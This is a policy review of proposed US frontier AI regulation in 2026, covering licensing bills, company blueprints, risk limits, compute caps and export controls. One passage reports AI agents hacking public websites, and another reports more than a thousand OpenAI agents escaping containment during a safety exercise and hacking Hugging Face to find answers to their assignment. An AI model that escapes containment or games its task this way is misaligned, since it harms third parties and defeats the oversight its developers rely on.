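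None of these laws requires developers to get permission. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This was closer to a safety test, but the legislature dropped it in negotiations with the governor.

The penalties are also too small to change a race by themselves. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might deter them more, because disclosures and audits give customers and courts evidence they can use against a careless company.

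Much also depends on what companies choose to promise in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. Under such laws, a company that promises little has few commitments it could violate. To address this, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes requiring every framework to meet minimum federal standards.

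### Approval bills in Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, S.2938, in 2025. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company that released one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. This is close to a licence, but the company would only have to cooperate with the tests, not pass them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents hacked into public websites and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about extinction.

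Other senators were discussing a draft bill that would go further by letting the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could also demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled.

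Most of the other federal bills would not require approval:

- A bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.
- A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about advanced AI.
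- A Senate bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules, as Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported.

In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee added her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against smothering innovation, and Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. No federal approval requirement had become law by early December 2026.

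The government was nevertheless stopping releases. In June, it temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and in August, ARI wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes an administration that had removed oversight in 2025 and was now turning to drastic powers, such as trade restrictions, without a coherent strategy.

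American developers may therefore already face something like a licensing requirement, but with no published test to prepare for. The official federal scheme, created by an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes the criticism that the same body sets the scheme's standards and checks models against them, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. A licensing law could be stricter than the current arrangement and still be fairer, if its criteria were public and companies could appeal.

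### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The national rules would build on the three state laws and include annual audits and protection for unreleased model weights. They would go beyond the state laws by giving a formal role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. Congress would then override state laws that deal with the same risks.

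Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide how to proceed. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint line by line in a commentary of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan concludes that an evaluator that can't withhold permission works more like a well-funded government testing team than a gate. The blueprint preserves legal liability for severe harm, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. Khan calls the deadline rule "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission"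 and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

Her objection to the deadline is even stronger when developers are racing. They tend to release models close together, so CAISI would be most likely to fall behind when competition was fiercest. If it could finish four evaluations before a deadline and five companies applied, one model would be released untested.

Even so, the plan could slow a race over releases. If every evaluation took three months, A and B would both have to wait that long, whatever CAISI found. But a company could keep training more powerful models and using them internally while it waited. OpenAI itself expects competition to grow as AI speeds up AI research, and much of that research happens before any public release.

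Khan's other main worry is that Congress could cancel state laws before a federal system is ready to replace them, leaving developers for a time with neither. Congress could cancel the laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests and train the staff for a federal system. There is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

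Anthropic published a stricter plan eight days later (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would review each company's own assessment of its catastrophic risks. Anthropic's suggested options include letting an agency act if the evaluation is missing or inadequate, or if it finds a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to release further models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

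Under Anthropic's plan, a developer could release a model unless the agency objected, whereas a licence would make it wait for approval. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court before blocking a release, with a faster procedure for imminent danger. That would protect companies from a vindictive official, but the government would need to notice the problem in time. Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures in its plan.

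### A limit on each company's risk

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers several tentative ideas developed in about a week. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario supplied two of Gan's numbers. The paper rates a legal limit on the risk each company creates as the best of these ideas, if the government could run it well.

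The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each frontier company as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require every company to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

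A risk limit would let companies go faster by doing safety work. In an ordinary race, a company gains speed by moving engineers from safety to capability research, but under a risk limit that move would raise its estimated risk and might force it to slow down. Companies would also have a reason to choose AI designs that are less efficient but easier to monitor, and to decide in advance who can withdraw a misbehaving model. Because the assessors would look at internal work, the limit would cover the period before release that OpenAI's evaluations would miss.

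The example limit of 1 percent a month is extremely high. Lifland and colleagues chose it to match their guess that a full-speed race would carry a 75 percent risk of AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies at 1 percent a month would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* finds that the highest tolerances proposed for accidents killing at least 1,000 people range from one in 10,000 a year to one in 10 billion. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 11 percent a year, which is more than a thousand times the loosest of these tolerances, and an AI takeover would be a much worse disaster than the accidents they cover.

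The arithmetic also shows how a safety rule can turn into a limit on competition. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group, notes that discussions of risk management often focus on single companies, although society bears the risk from all of them together. If each company brings its own risk, the total depends on how many there are:

| Companies | Monthly limit for each | Combined risk after 17 months |
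|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 40% |
| 5 | 1% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 40% |

When a new company arrives, the regulator would have to accept more danger, tighten every company's limit or turn the newcomer away. Existing companies would have a respectable reason to ask the regulator to keep new competitors out. The AI Futures Project doesn't want that to happen. *AI 2040*, its plan for an international agreement, would let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, which would require a far lower limit for each.

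The scheme depends even more on the quality of the estimates. If three assessors put a company's risk at 0.5, 1 and 3 percent, the equally weighted average is 1.5 percent and the company is over the limit. With weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the average is 0.95 percent and the company can continue. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the use of such numbers. The objection is serious because regulators can't check forecasts of extinction against a record of past extinctions.

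*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes relying on AI forecasters with read-only access to every laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would predict specific events, such as a biological disaster, up to a year ahead. Regulators could at least test them on milder, more frequent events, though a good record on those might not carry over to catastrophes.

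Lifland and colleagues list other weaknesses themselves. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and it is hard to build an institution that resists such pressure. A hostile government could use the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove because the estimates are judgements. Companies might also concentrate on lowering next month's risk and neglect slower research on controlling more powerful systems. The group's simpler proposals, including limits on how companies use their computing power, would be easier to check and harder to abuse.

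### How regulation could protect incumbents

*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The most familiar way licensing could serve large incumbents is by imposing costs that are harder for smaller companies to bear. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10 percent for a company with $500 million. However, a company challenging the frontier developers already needs billions of dollars for chips, so a compliance bill of this size would rarely decide whether it could compete.

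Waiting for a license could hurt a new company more than an established one. An established developer can keep selling its approved models while an agency reviews the next one. A new company with no product might spend $50 million a month on staff and computing power, so a three-month review would cost it $150 million while it had no revenue.

Capture can also happen through the standards. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. In OpenAI's plan, CAISI would write the tests for recursive self-improvement (RSI) but develop them with the companies and use their measurements. Khan thinks this influence would last longer than any particular law, because "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". The benchmark might also suit the way the largest companies already work, and a challenger with a different approach could then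 fail a test that had little to do with danger.

Outside assessors may not be independent either. Tech Policy Press describes many as small organisations that could come to depend financially on the companies they examine. Anthropic suggests paying them from a common fund and assigning the best ones at random. Khan points out that the government could do the work itself, since there are only about five frontier developers.

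Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the copies or take them back. A licence that required monitoring, or the ability to withdraw a model, would therefore in practice ban open release at the frontier. That might prevent some misuse, but it would also protect companies that sell access to closed models from one source of cheap competition.

Licensing frontier developers would offer one less way to protect incumbents if the regulator judged safety without judging whether the market needs another competitor. In US aviation, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Alfred Kahn thought the airlines had captured, decided whether the public needed another airline on a route, and it admitted no new major national carrier in four decades. After Congress ended this control in 1978, new airlines entered the market while another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration,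 went on checking aircraft for safety.

Safety licensing has its own form of capture, however, in which the regulator depends on the expertise of the companies it licenses. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. CAISI might depend on AI companies in the same way.

### Do exemptions solve the problem?

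Most current proposals exempt small developers, so the complaint that they would crush ordinary start-ups is weak. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic proposes combining thresholds for compute and company size. Neither would cover Apertus, the public Swiss model, which was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Size limits also address part of Ball's worry that compute thresholds will become outdated. If 10²⁵ FLOP becomes cheap, a small company that crosses it will still be exempt until its revenue or research spending is large. Anthropic's spending test covers laboratories that a revenue test alone would miss, since a laboratory could raise billions and build a dangerous model before it had earned anything. OpenAI promises not to lock "today's industry structure into law", but its blueprint doesn't specify the threshold or who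 would pay for evaluations.

Exemptions help less when a company is trying to join the leaders. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier. A well-designed exemption can limit these requirements to serious challengers, but those are the companies incumbents fear. Exempting them too would defeat the purpose of the law, because their models could be as dangerous as anyone else's.

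Ball would make the system voluntary. Developers could choose among government-authorised private certifiers, and a certified company would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Competition among certifiers might limit capture by any one of them, and nobody would need permission to enter the market. But companies might look for the most lenient certifier, which Ball tries to prevent, and the developer most willing to take risks could stay out.

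### What companies' lobbying reveals

Some of the largest developers have opposed strict rules, which suggests that such rules don't mainly protect them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Later, a political fund backed by Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York.

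This record counts against the simplest version of the capture argument. It fits better with companies trying to replace strict or varied rules with milder ones. OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, when Congress was nowhere near creating them, and by 2026 it supported evaluations that couldn't block a release, together with a federal override of state laws. Anthropic's support for stronger powers fits that pattern less well, though the company too might expect to cope with regulation more easily than its rivals.

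Trump gave another reason for suspicion, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer is that firms in a race may want rules that bind them all because, as Bueno de Mesquita said in the UChicago Harris article, "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". A rule that made both A and B wait would also raise each firm's profit from 8 to 10.

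A licence that kept out a third firm could raise their profits too. If all three firms waited and shared the same 20, each would earn about 6.7, so excluding the newcomer would be worth 3.3 to A. A would support a licence whether it wanted to escape the race or exclude a competitor, so the terms it asks for are better evidence of its motive. A firm that wants only to escape the race has no reason to oppose exemptions for companies far from the frontier, or to insist on helping to write the tests.

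Someone worried about a race may see even exclusion as useful. Dziuda suggests that governments may need to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety work and new capabilities. But a licence that shuts out challengers also makes winning more valuable, because the winner would face less competition afterwards. Unless the government also limited their profits, the protected companies could race harder.

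## Can a limit on training compute restrain competition?

A licence can keep a reckless company out of the market, but licensed companies can still race to train larger models than their rivals. A *compute cap* is a legal ceiling on the training compute of any model, or on the size of computing clusters. In Gan's model, a speed rule that applied to every competitor reduced the danger far more than removing one competitor did. A cap is probably the closest thing to such a rule that inspectors could check.

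### Why chips are the lever

Better AI comes from new ideas and skilled people as well as from computing power, but inspectors can measure computing power more easily than ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that they come from a concentrated supply chain, and that a frontier developer needs thousands of them. A large cluster also uses enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

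The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach three levels of training compute, if each H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 290 days |

MIRI's draft would ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect gamers or most small businesses. Someone who hid 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, unless they could link many such hidden sets together.

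### Four plans

A proposal by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling the MAGIC proposal suggested in 2023. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or Apertus, the Swiss public model. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

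Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would allow a thousand times as much training compute. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against building AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. An example in its appendixes caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. The second limit matters because a developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer.

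Aguirre also sets rules for counting computation. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, the small model's total includes the computation that went into the large one. Without this rule, a company could transfer a large model's abilities to a small one and count only the small one's computation. But discarded trial models don't count towards the total, so a company with more chips could still run more experiments and keep the best result.

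*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. The first, called Safety, would stop work on the most powerful models for 20 years to give people time to learn how to build safe ones.

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has reached a legislature. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, so the compute limit is a temporary step towards licensing. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

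| Plan | Ceiling | Whom it binds | How authorities would check | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed above 10²² | Member countries, led by the United States and China | Monitored data centres, inspectors, intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers | When researchers have a record of solving safety problems over several years and agree that their methods work, possibly after decades |
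| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | Companies with ties to the United States, then all signatory countries | Controls built into chips, and reports to national and international agencies | When an international agency judges a higher limit safe |
| *A Narrow Path* | A halt to the most powerful models | Countries that join its treaty | International institutions | After 20 years |
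| Sanders-Casar Act | A pause at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a ban on superintelligence at any size | Anyone under American law | A federal department that monitors frontier systems throughout their lives | The pause ends when the department is ready. The ban has no end date |

The ceiling affects who can compete as well as how fast they advance. A thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so hundreds of organisations could afford to match the leaders under MIRI's plan if the authorities approved their runs. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP, only a few of the richest companies could reach it. A low cap might therefore create more competitors, each with much weaker models.

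Sanders has also proposed a limit on data centres. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt construction of new ones until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes wording that also covers upgrades. But companies could keep using their existing data centres, so the bill would protect the firms that had built the most and still let them train larger models by running their chips for longer.

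### How a fixed ceiling weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If training efficiency doubles every d months, a ceiling of C allows training after t months that is worth

C × 2^(t/d)

at the efficiency of the starting date. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, which makes d about 7.6 months. The table applies that rate to MIRI's ceiling and to its limit on unmonitored chips.

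| Time since the cap began | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth | Ceiling needed to stand still | Unmonitored H100s allowed, to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | Less than 1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | Less than 1 |

Two years of ordinary progress thus make the ceiling nine times weaker. This has arguably happened once already, since MIRI chose the same training limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, that a draft treaty had proposed two years earlier. That draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), was modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

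Training efficiency may now be improving faster. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR measured what models can do, not how much compute companies need to train them. But if training efficiency also began to improve twice as fast, d would be 3.8 months and the ceiling would be 81 times weaker after two years.

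Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. A similar advance could make a cap lose most of its effect before anyone had time to revise it.

Aguirre would let the international agency keep lowering the ceiling, but that works for only a few years. The last column of the table soon reaches a single chip, and inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

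Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Governments would prohibit work on more capable general models, and on anything that would make the agreement harder to verify. Approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only listed methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules. To catch secret work, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

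That argument was stronger in 2025. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and a government can't interview a million copies of a program as it can human researchers. Scher and colleagues had warned that if someone trained an AI able to automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. If Sanders and Casar are right, MIRI's draft already needs to control both.

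The Sanders-Casar bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", whatever its training compute. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Reason also lists the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Better algorithms can't weaken a ban on abilities as they can a compute limit, but a developer has to know in advance whether a model will have the banned abilities. Reason objects that the bill covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that by the sponsors' description it would outlaw models already in use.

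A compute threshold is much clearer but tracks danger less closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models are harmless and some small ones may be harmful. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold to decide which models need a closer look, and updating it regularly. MIRI would instead ban training above its cap, and accepts that this would stop some harmless models.

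### When fewer resources make a race more dangerous

Cutting developers' resources doesn't always make them safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster when AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make a disaster less likely when there are few enough firms that winning still has a positive value, and more likely when there are so many that winning has a negative value but firms race anyway.

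A limit on computing power can lead a firm to cut safety more than speed. In an uncrowded race, according to UChicago Harris, more resources let a firm spend more on safety as well as on capabilities. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a firm with 100 units of computing power puts 60 into speed and 40 into safety. If a government takes away half, the firm might keep 40 for speed, to stay in the race, and leave only 10 for safety. AGI would then arrive later but be more dangerous.

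In a crowded race, each firm would rather that nobody built AGI, and it holds back partly in the hope of delaying a bad outcome. If its rivals have more resources, that outcome will come soon whatever the firm does. Its own caution then delays the outcome less, so it is more likely to use extra chips to go faster. Taking chips away from every firm should therefore help restrain the race. The United States has about five frontier developers, and nobody can say whether that is above or below the critical number that makes a race crowded.

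This finding counts more against a moratorium on data centres than against a ceiling on training runs. A moratorium limits the computing power available for all of a firm's work, including safety research. Under a ceiling, a firm could test a smaller model with the chips it had planned to use for a larger one. The finding also concerns only the danger if AGI arrives, so a ceiling strict enough to prevent AGI for decades could reduce the overall danger even if it left developers with less to spend on safety.

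### Export controls restrain one side

The United States already limits access to computing power, but only for other countries. Since 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on chip exports to "high-risk actors", has been in committee since April. A common cap would slow both competitors, whereas an export control slows only the one it targets.

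The safety argument is that A then has a longer lead, which gives it time to stop and test. But A may not use the time that way. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China. A government that thinks this way will probably use a longer lead to get further ahead. China has reason to build its own chips and to treat the controls as an attempt to defeat it. A separate Chinese supply chain would make a later cap harder to verify, because inspectors would have more factories to watch and would know less about what those factories made.

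On the other hand, the controls leave fewer chips in China to find, and they give the United States something to offer in negotiations. Under MIRI's draft agreement, countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, while members could use both under supervision. So China could get chips by accepting the same limits as everyone else. Under the existing American controls, it gains no chips by slowing its own AI development.

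A pause in one country restrains only that country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Aguirre proposes that the United States pause first and tell other countries that it might resume if they don't follow, which resembles the best strategy in a stag hunt. Sanders and Casar propose a pause without this condition, but they say in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the United States would also pursue international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence abroad.

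### Could anyone enforce a cap?

A country might hide chips, and those that already exist are the hardest to track. Some plans would track only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, however small their share of the total. They also reject voluntary declarations, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Governments would instead combine sales records, electricity use, satellite and other intelligence, tips from insiders and surprise inspections.

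Monitoring could eventually happen inside the chips. Aguirre would require any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ calculations a second, about 1,000 H100s at top speed, to get regular permission from a remote "governor". Keep the Future Human describes metering, in which the governor approves a fixed amount of training or use and the chips stop when it runs out. A developer could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation that went into a model. Scher and colleagues think such methods are too immature to rely on, since an owner could refuse to install the software. Under their proposal, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

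Finding a violation is easier than stopping one. A government that left the agreement and seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass MIRI's ceiling in about seven hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Other countries would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but the draft agreement also lets them disrupt a project by other means, which could lead to the kind of attack on data centres that Katzke and Futerman feared. Destroying the world's AI chips would give everyone much more warning, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

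The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. MIRI's draft agreement would have to work better, because its supporters believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. They admit that leaders might one day have to choose between accepting the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

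### Lost benefits and government power

A long halt would delay whatever good more capable AI might do. MIRI's draft accepts this delay, but would let people keep using existing models and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Keep the Future Human predicts that AI built as a tool would remain an enormous industry, with heavy demand for chips to train and run smaller models. That is more plausible under Aguirre's ceiling, which is higher than MIRI's. MIRI's ceiling would make it illegal for a university to train a better general model than Apertus, even for a good purpose. A halt is worth these losses if the risk of extinction is near the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues use in their argument, but it is much harder to defend if the risk is tiny.

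Critics also fear the powers that enforcement would require. Governments would track chips, watch researchers and decide which ideas people could pursue. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because someone who controlled a superintelligence would have power that no government has ever had. They expect that only one to ten people might have that control. They propose to limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

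Their reply is persuasive about superintelligence but less so about the agreement itself. At first only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council, so researchers in every other member country would work under limits that those two governments could change. The two governments might also find the surveillance useful for other purposes long before anyone was close to superintelligence.

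A more immediate worry about the American bill is its criminal penalties. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Reason magazine points out that the bill would outlaw mere possession of a system with one of the banned traits, and that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A researcher who downloaded a free model that could deceive people might be at risk, unless prosecutors or the new department read the law more narrowly.

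### Reception in Congress and beyond

Some kind of halt has considerable public support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. But Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and proposed that governments start by being open with each other and add limits in stages.

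Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) connects the announcement with an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The sponsors' first summary described a ban on AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which covers most definitions of AGI. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, the definition required a system to exceed human abilities.

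Some employees of the affected companies supported the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" and a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the present course would most likely end in catastrophe. Others who fear advanced AI thought the bill went too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

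Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The sponsors introduced the bill the week Trump was hosting Xi Jinping in Washington, and Sanders urged the two presidents to agree on limits. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted them to start with basic inspections and safety standards.

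The bill had not become law by December 2026 and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and he thought such a bill might attract some Republicans. It would resemble MIRI's limits on research more than MIRI's ceiling on training compute.

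## Is it safer to have fewer developers or more?

*Consolidation* would reduce the number of AI developers through mergers, laws or a single project. *Deconcentration* would spread AI development, ownership or access among more parties. People who favour consolidation mostly fear an accident or a loss of control, both of which become more likely when developers rush to beat their rivals. People who favour deconcentration mostly fear that a company, a government or a small group will use AI to dominate everyone else.

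Someone can fear both losing control of AI and a small group seizing power, so whether fewer developers would be safer depends largely on which risk is larger. Suppose that merging all the developers would cut the first risk by a quarter but raise the second from 4 to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and the table counts the two disasters as equally bad.

| Risk of losing control with several developers | The same risk with one developer | Change in the two risks combined |
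|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 4 points worse |
| 24% | 18% | None |
| 60% | 45% | 9 points better |

People in the first and last rows of the table disagree about what a merger would do. Even if they agreed about all its effects, their different positions could still lead them to disagree about whether it should happen.

### One Western project

The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. It examines four things that would change if the American developers were merged, or if all but the leader were closed.

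The main reason to want a single project is that it would have no domestic rival. Davidson and Hadshar think this would help less than it seems to. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Companies also have some reasons to compete on safety. They can look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. But it is hard for customers to tell, because they can't see how a model would behave if it were much more capable. One reader replied that no such "race to the top" had appeared, and that companies had shared little safety research that was directly useful for a competitor's products.

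The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the companies' chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it better. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, even with a long lead.

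A single project could also be either more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. One reader gave a hypothetical example in which a spy agency has a 50 percent chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the agency would have to divide its efforts and might have only a 33 percent chance against each, but its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 70 percent. If the government helped all three companies and cut each chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 27 percent. Davidson and Hadshar add that a single project would be a more attractive target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. They expect it to be better at keeping out weaker thieves than at keeping out China.

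They worry most about the fourth change, in who holds power. A single project would have no rival companies whose experts could expose wrongdoing. It could keep its best models to itself, whereas a company that did so would lose customers to competitors. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project much more closely than five companies. Rules could limit the project's power, but it might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

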